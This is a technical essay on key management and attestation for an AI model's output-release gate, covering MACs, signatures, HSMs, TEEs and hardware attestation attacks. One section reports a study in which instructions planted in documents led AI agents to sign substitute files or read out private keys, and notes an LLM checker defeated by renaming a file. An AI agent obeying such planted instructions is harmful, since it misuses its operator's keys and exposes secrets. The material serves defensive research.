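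NIST standardised two post-quantum signature methods in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of ML-DSA depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which makes it the more cautious choice for a ten-year record, though its signatures are larger and slower to make. NIST moved nine other signature candidates to a third round of evaluation in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

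The US timetable became firmer on 27 October 2026, when NIST published the final version of its transition plan, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum methods to establish shared keys |
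| After 2030 | NIST deprecates Ed25519, ECDSA and other vulnerable public-key methods: owners may still use them if they accept the risk |
| 31 December 2031 | The most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the vulnerable methods |

The White House's June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) and a budget office memorandum set the deadlines for sensitive systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), the period from 2030 to 2035 is meant for lower-risk systems that are hard to change. These rules don't bind every private company, but an AI provider with federal customers may have to follow them.

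During the move to post-quantum signatures, the validator can sign each authorisation with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. The gate must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, an attacker could forge whichever was weaker. MeriTalk reports that NIST regards such combinations as temporary, because they add cost and complexity. If the gate is in firmware and the provider can't update the code that checks signatures, the provider has to install a post-quantum method before the device goes into service.

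## Where a trust-domain boundary needs a public-key operation

Das suggests that public-key operations may suit the boundaries between trust domains, while routine decisions within a domain can be made without them. A MAC is enough for a validator and a gate that can safely share a key, but his advice about boundaries is too vague to guide a design. Companies routinely authenticate messages to one another with only a shared secret, and Das doesn't explain which boundaries need more than that.

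Three questions about each link settle most cases:

- Must the component that checks the message be unable to mint one?
- Will somebody have to convince a third party later that the message is genuine?
- Do the two ends lack a shared secret?

If the two ends lack only a shared secret, they need a public-key operation once, to set one up. If somebody will have to convince a third party of who sent a message, the sender has to sign the message or a record containing its hash, because either holder of a MAC key could have written the message.

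A checker that can create valid tags can do harm only if someone else would accept them. Signatures are the usual solution in that case, but the checker can instead send each tag to a separate service that holds the keys, as Fly.io's servers do, or look up a handle in a table it can't write to. Both alternatives fail if the checker can't reach the service it depends on.

### Five links in the partner's evaluation

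| Link | Must the checker be unable to mint? | Must a third party be convinced later? | Do the ends lack a shared secret? | Public-key operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker to validator | No | No | When a worker starts | Once per worker |
| Validator to gate | No, if each gate has its own keys | No | When either is new | Once per pair or per epoch |
| Gate to partner | No | Only if the partner may have to prove what the model wrote | At first contact | Once per connection, plus a signature on any response that may be disputed |
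| Provider to auditor | Yes | Yes | Usually | A signature on each list |
| New gate to the provider's key service | Yes, if several gates would share one enrolment secret | No | Yes | Once per gate |

Messages from a worker to the validator cross a trust-domain boundary, but they do not need signatures. A MAC is enough, provided that each worker has its own key. When a worker submits a response for approval, the validator must identify that worker so that it can cut off a compromised one. If all the workers shared one key, any of them could impersonate another. The validator could use a worker's key to forge a request, but this would give it no additional power, because it can already approve any release.

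A provider may start hundreds of workers when demand rises, and each needs a key. Das points out that existing workers can keep running while the provider sets up a new one, so the public-key operation delays only the new worker.

Minting is a danger between the validator and the gates only if several gates share a key. Giving each gate its own MAC key removes the danger as effectively as signatures do, so preventing minting doesn't always require public-key cryptography.

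The partner receives the response over an encrypted connection. If the partner forged a response from the provider and kept it private, it would deceive no one else. But the partner is evaluating the model and may publish what it finds. If it reports that the model gave instructions for a dangerous experiment, the provider could deny that the model wrote them. The connection's tags wouldn't settle the dispute, because the partner's computer held the keys to make them. The partner would need the provider's signature on that response, made when the provider sent it.

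The auditor may have to convince a court and can't do that with a MAC, so the validator signs. One signature can cover a list of the day's releases instead of a single release.

A new gate shares no secret with the rest of the system. The provider could install the same enrolment secret in every gate before delivery, but anyone who extracted it from one gate could then enrol an impostor. A different secret for each gate avoids this if someone can deliver it safely and keep a matching copy. Otherwise, the gate can create its own key pair and give the provider only the public key. The provider must still confirm that the public key came from the new gate, either through attestation or by having a technician read the key's hash from the machine during installation.

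### A handshake followed by MACs

Most secure connections use public-key cryptography to authenticate the two ends and agree on a secret, then use only symmetric methods. Das's design allows this arrangement. It puts attestation and key establishment on a "slow path", which runs at the start and occasionally afterwards, and keeps each release decision on a local "fast path". Das does not specify a protocol for agreeing on the keys.

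Suppose gate 41 and validator 2 each have a signature key pair and know the other's public key. They can agree on a MAC key using the elliptic-curve point B from Ed25519, or a similar one:

1. The gate picks a random secret number x and sends the point xB.
2. The validator picks its own random number y and sends yB. It signs both points and both components' names.
3. The gate checks the signature, then signs the same information for the validator to check.
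4. The gate computes x(yB) and the validator computes y(xB). Both get the same point, xyB, which an eavesdropper can't practically calculate from xB and yB.
5. Both use HMAC to derive a MAC key from that point, adding their names, the epoch and the purpose, "release authorisation".

From then on, the validator protects each authorisation with an HMAC tag. A session that covers 10,000 releases needs a few public-key operations at the start and none afterwards.

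The signatures prevent an attacker from agreeing on one key with the gate and another with the validator, then relaying and altering the messages between them. The names prevent a subtler mismatch, in which the gate treats a key as shared with validator 2 while validator 2 treats the same key as shared with somebody else.

Both ends should delete x and y after the handshake, so that somebody who steals the gate's private signing key a year later can't use it to recover the old session key. This matters little for authorisations that expired after 30 seconds, but more for the connection to the partner, where the session keys also encrypt the responses.

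TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, follows this pattern. In its current version, the server signs a hash of the handshake, and later data carry a symmetric tag. The partner usually identifies itself with an API key instead of a signature. But if the authorisation names the partner's public key as the destination, the partner must also sign during the handshake so that the gate can confirm that the party at the other end holds the matching private key.

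With 3 validators and 40 gates, the provider can run a separate handshake for each of the 120 pairs. Alternatively, all 43 components can connect to the key service, which derives the pair keys from its root and sends them over those connections. That needs only 43 handshakes, but the key service holds every pair key.

The handshake must check each component's role. If the certificates for gates and validators show only that the key belongs to the provider, a stolen gate, say gate 41, could connect to gate 18, pose as a validator and obtain a key that gate 18 accepts for authorisations. Gate 41's certificate should identify it as a gate, and gate 18 should accept authorisations only from validators.

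Revoking a certificate also doesn't end a session that is already open. If the provider discovers that validator 2 is compromised and revokes its certificate, the gates may keep accepting its tags until the session keys expire. To prevent this, the provider has to close those sessions or advance the epoch.

The drawback of this arrangement is that it gives outsiders no proof of which authorisations were sent. The signatures in the handshake show that validator 2 and gate 41 set up a connection, but they don't cover the authorisations sent over it. Designers of private messaging systems value this lack of proof, because a recipient can't use the tags to prove what a sender wrote. A provider that needs such proof has to sign its records separately.

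### Boundaries crossed with a shared secret

Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT in the 1980s, lets users of one organisation reach services in another without public-key cryptography. Each organisation runs a realm, in which a central server shares a secret key with every user and service. If Alice in realm A wants to use a file server in realm B, the process works like this:

1. The administrators of A and B agree in advance on an inter-realm key and install it in both central servers.
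2. Alice's central server gives her a ticket that contains her name and a temporary key. It encrypts the ticket with the inter-realm key, in a form that reveals any change.
3. Alice presents the ticket to the central server of realm B, which decrypts it and issues a second ticket, encrypted with the file server's key.
4. The file server decrypts the second ticket and learns that the user is Alice.

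The central server of realm B could forge Alice's first ticket, because it also holds the inter-realm key. Forging it would serve no purpose, since the server already controls who may use the services in realm B. Some versions of Kerberos can use public keys when a user first logs in, but crossing between realms doesn't require them.

The drawback is the number of secrets, since linking 100 organisations directly to one another would take 4,950 inter-realm keys. Kerberos also lets a user pass through intermediate realms, which reduces the number of keys, but each intermediate server could then impersonate users. Public keys scale better because an organisation can give the same public key to everybody.

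Webhooks are a more common example. A webhook is a request that one company's server sends to another's when something happens, such as a long job finishing. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Webhooks*, the company sends each one with an identifier, a timestamp and a "signature". When a customer registers an address for webhooks, OpenAI displays a secret once, and the customer stores it on the server that will check the messages.

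OpenAI's webhook "signature" is a MAC. Gareth Wilson, writing for Hookdeck, which sells webhook services, identifies it as HMAC-SHA256 in a shared format called Standard Webhooks. The value in OpenAI's example fits this because it decodes to 32 bytes, while an Ed25519 signature has 64. The customer's server joins the identifier, timestamp and message body, computes the tag with its copy of the secret and compares it with the tag it received. The timestamp lets the server reject old messages, and the identifier lets it ignore a second delivery of the same event. Google gives developers similar code that uses a stored secret to check webhooks from its Gemini models.

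A shared secret works here because a customer who forged a webhook would deceive only their own server, and neither side normally has to prove to anyone else that the message arrived. But if a webhook triggered a payment that the two companies later disputed, neither could prove who had written it. The Standard Webhooks format therefore also has an Ed25519 option, which lets customers check messages but not create them.

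The customer relies on public-key cryptography once, when OpenAI's website displays the secret over TLS. Kerberos administrators can avoid public-key cryptography when sharing the inter-realm key by physically carrying it between sites.

### AWS Signature Version 4 and 4A

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, uses both approaches for the same task. Its customers' programs have to authenticate each request they send. AWS's *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests* describes the standard method, which is again a MAC despite its name. AWS gives the customer a secret access key, and the customer's program derives a narrower key from it:

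date key = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, date)

region key = HMAC(date key, region)

service key = HMAC(region key, service)

signing key = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")

The program uses the last key to compute a tag over a summary of the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check the tag. The key works only for one service in one region on one day. Somebody who steals the derived key for storage in Frankfurt can't use it to make requests in Virginia, and can't recover the secret access key from it.

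This limit is inconvenient when the customer doesn't know which region will handle the request. InfoQ, a trade publication, describes a program that had to query a separate service for the right region before it could sign and send its request, which added a round trip. AWS could avoid this by giving every region a key that worked everywhere, but then an attacker who broke into one region could forge requests to all of them.

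Signature Version 4A solves this with ECDSA. The customer's program derives a key pair from the secret access key and signs the request once for a set of regions. Each region can check the signature with the public key but can't forge a request to the others. AWS needs a public-key operation here, even though it owns all the regions, because several checkers must accept the same message and none of them should be able to create it.

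Version 4A uses public-key signatures, but neither the customer nor AWS can use them to prove to an outsider who signed a request. AWS generated the secret access key, and anyone who has that key can derive the private key. In a dispute over who deleted some files, the customer could argue that AWS had kept a copy of the secret access key and signed the request itself. A signature can settle such a dispute only if the signer created the private key and nobody else ever held it.

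Checking release authorisations in multiple regions would also be risky unless the regions shared a record of used reservations. AWS normally limits replays by refusing requests that arrive more than five minutes after their timestamp, but a worker could easily use an approval twice in that time.

### A valid signature from the wrong key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which US officials link to the Chinese government, forged login tokens to read e-mail in Microsoft's cloud service. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, lists 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

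The tokens carried valid signatures because the group had obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer e-mail, since Microsoft had separate keys for companies and governments. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the public keys for both systems at one address, but it had not adequately updated the software that its own developers and its partners used to check tokens. As a result, the enterprise mail service accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, and the stolen key gave access to essentially any mailbox in the service.

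Microsoft was right to use public-key signatures, since the mail service could check tokens without being able to create them. But the service did not check whether the signing key had authority over the account. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that, without this error, the intrusion would have been far narrower and would not have affected any enterprise customer.

A release gate therefore needs more than a list of trusted keys. It needs to know what each key may approve:

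| Key | What the gate lets it approve | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Validator 2 | Any output class from Model A, to named customers | End of epoch 7 |
| Test validator | Responses from test models, to the provider's own staff | End of the test |
| Security officer | A second approval for log probabilities, never a release by itself | End of the month |
| Key that signs the auditor's list | Nothing | Not applicable |

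The gate should first work out from the release itself which keys are allowed to approve it, then check the signature against those keys. If it started with the key named in the authorisation and checked only that this key was on the list, it could repeat Microsoft's mistake. An attacker with the test validator's key could sign an approval for the partner's log probabilities, and the signature would be valid.

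Derived MAC keys provide part of this limit automatically. AWS's derived key for Frankfurt produces the wrong tag in Virginia, regardless of the rules there. A public key gives no such protection, because any gate that has it can check any message signed with the matching private key. With public keys, the limit exists only if the provider has written it into the gate's rules or into a certificate that the gate reads.

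The key was also seven years old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. It changed consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them after the manual process caused a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active. A gate can prevent the use of old keys by rejecting each key after a fixed date, but a forgotten renewal would then stop all releases. The provider should automate key changes and practise them often, or it may face the same pressure to stop making them.

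Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft, but by the end of the board's review it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published an account attributing the theft to a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later found no evidence of a dump containing the key, but didn't correct the account until March 2024. A provider may also never learn how it lost a key, so it has to put limits on that key beforehand.

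The State Department, not Microsoft, found the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written. The alert used a log of access to individual e-mails, which Microsoft then supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft's identity system had never issued the forged tokens, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that a check for tokens that didn't match Microsoft's normal way of generating them could probably have stopped or exposed the attack. A release gate that looks up each reservation already makes a stronger check. The provider can also compare the gates' logs with the validator's list of the authorisations it issued. If a gate accepted one that isn't on the list, somebody else has the key.

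### Receipts are not authorisations

Several Internet-Drafts from March 2026 propose signing a record of each inference, which is one run of a model on one request. Like Das's draft, they have no IETF endorsement. These records can help the auditor or a partner who has to prove what a model wrote, but they don't authorise the release of a response.

In Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt design, the program that runs the model signs the receipt with Ed25519 after the model finishes, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without special tools. The design does not specify how a verifier knows that the key belongs to a protected machine, though it recommends creating the key inside the TEE and including the public key in the attestation.

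An auditor normally detects a missing receipt by a gap in the sequence numbers, but the numbering starts again when the program restarts. If a compromised worker suppressed its last receipt and then restarted, the auditor would see no gap.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes an ECDSA signature on every output. When the model streams its answer, the signature covers the complete text and arrives as the final event. By then the recipient has read the answer, so the signature can't have prevented its release. Sharif also allows signatures on individual chunks, which would let the recipient notice tampering sooner, but a recipient who ignored a missing signature would still have the text.

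Sharif argues that a signature over both request and response prevents the provider from denying what the model wrote. That depends on how long the public key remains available. Under his rules, the provider removes an old signing key from its published list after a recommended 30 days and keeps it only in its own archive. An auditor checking the provider's receipts months later would have to ask the provider for the key. The partner should therefore save the key when it receives the response.

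A recipient can require a receipt before acting. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, intend their proofs mainly for auditors, but they let the receiving program require one before a risky action. The program might skip the proof for ordinary updates and require evidence from a TEE before a financial decision. For the most critical actions, they add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced the output, without revealing the model. They estimate that such a proof takes minutes to hours and currently works only for models with up to about 100 million parameters, far smaller than the leading language models.

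A missing receipt stops the action only if the receiving program enforces a rule requiring one. The proof establishes how the output was computed, but not whether the partner was entitled to it.

An auditor also can't count releases by counting receipts. In Das's example, a worker may compute response 101 and sign a genuine receipt for it before the gate withholds the response. The auditor would then find 101 receipts, but the partner would have received only 100 responses. To check the limit, the auditor needs the gate's record of what it sent.

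## Keys held in hardware

The designs so far work only if attackers can't copy the secret keys. In Wang's prototype, the agent's own account could read the file that held the key, and Microsoft never found out how it lost the key behind the forged e-mail logins. A provider can make copying much harder by choosing a better place for each key:

| Location | Who can use the key | Who can extract it | When the provider replaces the machine |
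|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | The program, and anyone who takes control of it | Anyone who can read the machine's memory, including its administrators | The new machine needs a copy of the key or a new key |
| Key-management service | Any program with permission to call the service | Nobody who merely calls it, but possibly the service's operator | The key stays in the service, and the new machine needs only permission to call it |
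| Hardware security module (HSM) | Any program that can log in to it | Nobody, by design, though administrators can usually copy keys to another HSM in encrypted form | A new server connects to the same HSM; a new HSM needs the encrypted copy or new keys |
| TPM | Software on that machine with permission to call the chip | Nobody, by design | The new machine's TPM creates its own key |
| TEE | The code inside the TEE | Nobody, by design, including the host's administrators | The new machine has to pass attestation and obtain the key again |
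| Accelerator's device key | The accelerator's own firmware, mainly to sign attestation reports | Nobody, by design | The new accelerator has a different key |

"Nobody, by design" describes what the maker intended. Researchers extracted several such keys in 2025 and 2026.

A key-management service is a separate system that holds keys for many programs. Large services often run on HSMs, which are tamper-resistant devices built to hold keys. The table assumes that the service computes tags and signatures itself. Some products instead give the key to the program, which puts the key back in ordinary memory. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes this weakness in three common ways of storing keys for AI agents: plain files, software vaults, and isolated containers that receive the key only when they run. All three leave the key in memory that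 privileged software can read. The paper cites OpenClaw, an agent framework that lost private keys in under five minutes to instructions hidden in an e-mail.

A gate that calls a key-management service needs a credential, which often sits in ordinary memory. A thief who copies the credential can use the key until the provider cancels the credential, but the service logs what the thief does with the key. If the thief copies the key itself, the provider has to replace it everywhere and has no record of how the thief used it.

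Losing a gate's MAC keys when a machine breaks does little harm, because the key service can issue new ones. If the provider loses the private key that signs the auditor's lists, it can create a new pair, and the auditor can still check old lists with the old public key. A key that encrypts stored records needs a backup, because the provider can't read the records without it.

Das recommends device-local keys, keys sealed by a TEE, or keys derived from hardware. A MAC key can't be device-local if the validator and the gate run on different machines, because both need it. But the gate can have a device-local key pair, and the key service can encrypt the MAC key so that only that gate can decrypt it. A TEE can seal the key to keep it through a restart, encrypting it so that only approved code on the same processor can recover it. A processor can also derive a key from a built-in secret each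 time it starts, so the key doesn't have to be stored. If either method ties the key to one exact version of the code, an updated gate can't recover the old key and has to request it again.

### Using a key through a PKCS#11 handle

Programs commonly use HSMs, TPMs and smart cards through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface. Suppose the validator keeps the private key for the auditor's lists in an HSM:

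1. The provider has the HSM generate the key pair and mark the private key as non-extractable.
2. The validator opens a session with the HSM and logs in with a PIN.
3. It asks for the key labelled "auditor's list". The HSM returns a handle, such as the number 5.
4. The validator sends the list and the number 5. The HSM looks up the key, computes the signature and returns it.
5. When the validator closes the session, the handle stops working.

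The private key never enters the validator's memory, so an attacker who copies all of that memory gets only the PIN and a number that is meaningless outside the session. PKCS#11 also lets a provider import an existing key, but an earlier copy may survive elsewhere. Sambrook and Sovio therefore consider a key generated on the device stronger.

PKCS#11 also has separate settings for making a MAC tag and checking one. The provider can switch off tag-making for the gate's copy of a MAC key and lock the setting. An attacker who takes over gate 17 can then use the HSM to check tags but not to make them. This gives a MAC one of the main advantages of a signature, as long as nobody extracts the key. This approach requires a device that supports MAC keys, and the TPM library that Sambrook and Sovio used offers programs only public-key pairs.

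Only one route should lead to a key. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a checking program examines every request from an AI agent before passing it to the hardware, but ordinary software such as Git can also call the hardware directly. If both routes led to the same key, an agent able to run shell commands could get signatures without any checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for the agent and for people's own tools. A validator's key needs the same protection from maintenance scripts and test programs on the validator's machine.

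### Attestation of a confidential GPU and its gate

A TEE on a new machine has none of the provider's keys, so before sending any, the provider has to find out what code it runs. Suppose the provider rents a server and runs gate 41 in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. The machine also has a confidential GPU. The cloud operator controls everything else on the server. Attestation could then work like this:

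1. During manufacture, the GPU's maker gives the chip a unique private key, the device key, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware and records its security settings. The results are its measurements.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU run a handshake, which the GPU signs with its device key or with another key that the device key has certified. Both ends derive a session key and use it to encrypt the data that passes between them, so the cloud operator can't read or change a response on its way to the gate.
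4. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements.
5. A verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with approved values.
6. The gate creates a key pair and requests a report from the main processor (CPU). This report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, the CPU's firmware version and a hash of the gate's new public key.
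7. The key service checks the CPU's report and the verifier's result. If both are acceptable, it encrypts gate 41's MAC keys with the gate's public key and sends them.

In a small system without a key service, the validator can carry out step 7 itself. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), in AMD's version of step 6 a separate security processor inside the chip signs the report, and the customer checks it against a chain of certificates that leads back to AMD.

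The hash of the gate's public key ties the report to the party that will receive the MAC keys. Without it, the cloud operator could forward a genuine report from gate 41 but attach its own public key, and the key service would encrypt the MAC keys for the operator. With the hash, only the measured virtual machine has the private key needed to decrypt the MAC keys.

The provider has to update the list of approved measurements, adding the new measurement before it installs a new version of the gate and removing the old one afterwards. If the old measurement stayed on the list, an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and still receive keys. The measurement must also cover the gate's settings. If the gate reads its rules from an unmeasured file, the cloud operator can change the rules while the report still shows approved code.

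A CPU report describes the virtual machine as it was at startup. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the approved code can use the gate's keys, and the earlier report would not show the attack.

Das suggests that attestation reports should also show whether release control is switched on, which policy and epoch are in force, whether the count resists rollback, and whether other exits have the same check. The partner or the auditor could use this to decide whether to trust the provider's system. But the code can report that other exits are closed even if they are not, so the verifier can rely on that claim only if somebody has examined the measured code and the machine's connections. Das calls his list illustrative, and his reference program produces no real attestation evidence.

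### Protection from copying, not from misuse

An attacker who controls the validator can get the HSM to sign an approval for release 101 without copying the key. The HSM signs because the request comes from a logged-in program. It can thus become a confused deputy, since it has the authority to sign but cannot check whether the request is legitimate.

Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei, tested AI agents that could ask a keystore to sign files. They planted instructions in material that the agents read, such as an order to sign a different file. They combined three ordinary tasks with four attacks and ran each combination four times with each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 144 trials without protections and 144 with the full set. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the unprotected trials and in none of the protected ones, where the 95% upper confidence bound on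 the success rate was 2.6%.

The baseline figure combines two different comparisons. For the attacks that sought a false signature, the key stayed behind the hardware interface and the researchers switched off only the checks around it. For the attack that sought the key itself, they put the key in an ordinary file that the agent could read. The results by type of attack were:

| Attack | Baseline condition | Successes at baseline | Successes with all checks |
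|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file | Key behind the hardware interface, checks off | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another file before starting the task | Key behind the hardware interface, checks off | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All | | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 |

The 18 false signatures are the evidence that a protected key isn't enough, because the agents obtained them without ever having the key.

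In the protected trials, the operator blocked those attacks by registering the SHA-256 hash of the file to be signed before the agent read anything. The checking program would not sign a file with any other hash, and the agent had no tool for changing the registered value. An attack could have succeeded only if the program had a bug or the attacker found another file with the same hash, so the fact that none succeeded is mostly a consequence of the design. The same is true of the attempts to read the key, because the protected system had no key file. The trials show that the program worked as intended, but they don't show that an HSM would resist an attacker trying to extract a key.

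The pre-committed hash does the same job as the output digest in a release authorisation, but the operator knows the correct file in advance. A validator can't know the hash of a response until a worker has computed the response, so it has to judge the response itself. Tool calls can come closer to the operator's position, for example by committing to a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice, as Sambrook and Sovio suggest.

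In their system, a second language model also checks the user's request against the file's name, size and the start of its hash. When the user had asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attack substituted appendix_b.txt, this check alone cut successful attacks from 54 of 60 to none. When the researchers renamed the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the check blocked none of 60 attempts, and 44 attacks succeeded, compared with 45 without the check. It was equally useless when the user's request didn't name a file. The researchers report this failure as a central finding and say that the system's security must not depend on the check.

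If the operator hasn't registered a hash, the system asks a person to approve the signature. This rule reduced successful attacks from 56 of 60 to none, but nobody answered the requests in those trials, so they timed out and the system refused to sign. In the tests of legitimate work, the test program approved them automatically. The experiments therefore don't show how often a real person would notice the wrong file. The prototype also doesn't limit the number of requests, so a tired operator might start approving them without looking.

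The researchers measured the 18.1% baseline after telling the models to follow every instruction they encountered, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. They did this so that the models' own caution wouldn't hide the effect of the checks. They also excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, from the total because only 1 of 48 attacks on it succeeded at baseline. Including it would lower the baseline to 14.1%. The trials used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM but has no physical protection. The software also passed its functional tests with a real TPM, but the researchers didn't repeat the attacks with the TPM. They assumed that the operating system was sound and that nobody attacked the hardware.

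The checks didn't interfere with legitimate work: the models completed all 10 of the ordinary tasks that they attempted with the protections on.

### Attestation keys extracted with physical access

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that breaks step 6 of the attestation. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory modules and their slots and recorded the encrypted data passing through it (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted bytes. The researchers worked out secrets by recognising repeated values, without breaking the encryption.

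Researchers extracted an Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. With this key, they could sign false reports for programs running outside any trusted execution environment. The attack required physical access and control of the server's operating system, but the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

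The false CPU reports also undermined GPU attestation. Without extracting the GPU's device key, the researchers presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running work without TEE protection. A remote verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine to show that the GPU is attached to it, and the stolen Intel key let the researchers fake that virtual machine.

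Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. If a provider kept a validator's signing key in such a machine, an attacker with physical access could extract it without forging an attestation report.

Intel and AMD both treated the attack as outside what their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, kept the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had taken the same view of WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on systems with older memory, though it accepted that those attacks could expose attestation keys. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no planned mitigations for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update can't change the encryption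 in existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of real attackers using the method and said software countermeasures were likely to be expensive.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a provider that runs its own guarded data centre, where an intruder would have to open a server and install a device unnoticed. It offers little reassurance to a provider that uses a TEE because it doesn't trust the company housing the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that well-guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs as an additional defence. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have begun to check where a machine is or to accept only listed processors. The key service could likewise refuse keys to any processor the provider hasn't listed, even if its report is valid. An attacker who extracted a key from a second-hand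 server then couldn't use it to pose as gate 41. The list wouldn't help if the attacker had physical access to a server with a listed processor.

### Flaws that need no physical access

A locked data centre also doesn't stop attacks made through software. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack on Milan, the first AMD server processors to support the company's current type of confidential virtual machine. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware. A cloud operator's administrators can have both without physical access to the server.

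AMD had designed these processors so that breaking old firmware wouldn't endanger new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and each firmware version gets a value that the chip computes by hashing the seed repeatedly. Older versions get values that have gone through more rounds:

seed for version 8 = H(seed for version 9)

Version 9 can compute the seed for version 8, but version 8 can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 9. An attacker who installs version 8 and exploits a flaw in it should therefore be unable to forge a report for version 9. Shen and Qin got around this by using an old flaw to run their own code on the security processor and extract the root seed. From that seed, they could compute the attestation key for any firmware version, including later ones, so updating the firmware doesn't help.

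AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the initial break-in as an old attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on later firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the seed, AMD replied that one of its experts believed no action was necessary, because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. This answer is unconvincing for this use because the attacker can reinstall the old firmware, and AMD introduced the versioned keys to make such a rollback harmless. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't show that later processors have the same weakness. A provider that doesn't trust its cloud operator should refuse to send keys to Milan servers, whatever firmware version appears in their reports.

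Vendors have repaired other flaws, but the key service may have to update its checks before a repair protects it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes from late 2025 and the minimum version number that an attestation report should show for each processor. If the key service doesn't raise the minimum version it accepts to match, it will keep sending keys to unrepaired machines.

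TPMs can have such flaws too. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* described two in the code that some TPMs are based on. A local attacker with high privileges could use one to get a certificate for a false TPM key and the other to falsify attestation keys. AMD released corrected firmware to computer makers between May and August, but server owners still have to install it.

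### Which guarantees fall

The consequences of an extraction depend on the key:

| Key obtained | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 17's MAC keys | Forge authorisations for gate 17 | Separate keys for each gate, and the reservation record |
| A validator's signing key | Forge authorisations for every gate, and entries in the auditor's list if the same key signs it | Removing the public key from the gates, and an outside record of the list |
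| One processor's attestation key | Pass off any program as an approved gate | A list of accepted processors, and removing this one from it |
| One processor's root seed | The same, for every firmware version | Removing the processor from service |

A stolen attestation key can do more damage than stolen MAC keys from one gate. If an attacker uses it to pass off their own program as gate 41, the key service sends that program gate 41's keys, and the workers may send it finished responses. The attacker can then read and release those responses, whatever the validator decides. Das accepts that his design gives no protection once an insider has compromised the part of the system that enforces it.

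Frequent key changes also help less in this case. A new epoch makes copied MAC keys useless, but a false gate with a stolen attestation key can request and receive the new ones, because its report still looks valid. It will keep receiving new keys until the provider identifies which processor the reports come from and removes that processor from the list.

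## Counting the cost per token, chunk and response

A hardware-held key is useful for releases only if the hardware can use it often enough, and the required rate depends on how much output each authorisation covers. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second for 200 customers, or 50 for each customer. This is realistic for a busy machine. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-GPU servers averaged about 14,800 output tokens a second while generating text.

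| One authorisation covers | Authorisations a second | Time one customer takes to receive that much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| A chunk of 16 tokens | 625 | 0.32 seconds |
| A response of 500 tokens | 20 | 10 seconds |

Das lets each provider choose what counts as one release. It can be a whole response, a segment of a stream, a batch or an internal data structure exported from the model. His design does not require a separate decision for every token.

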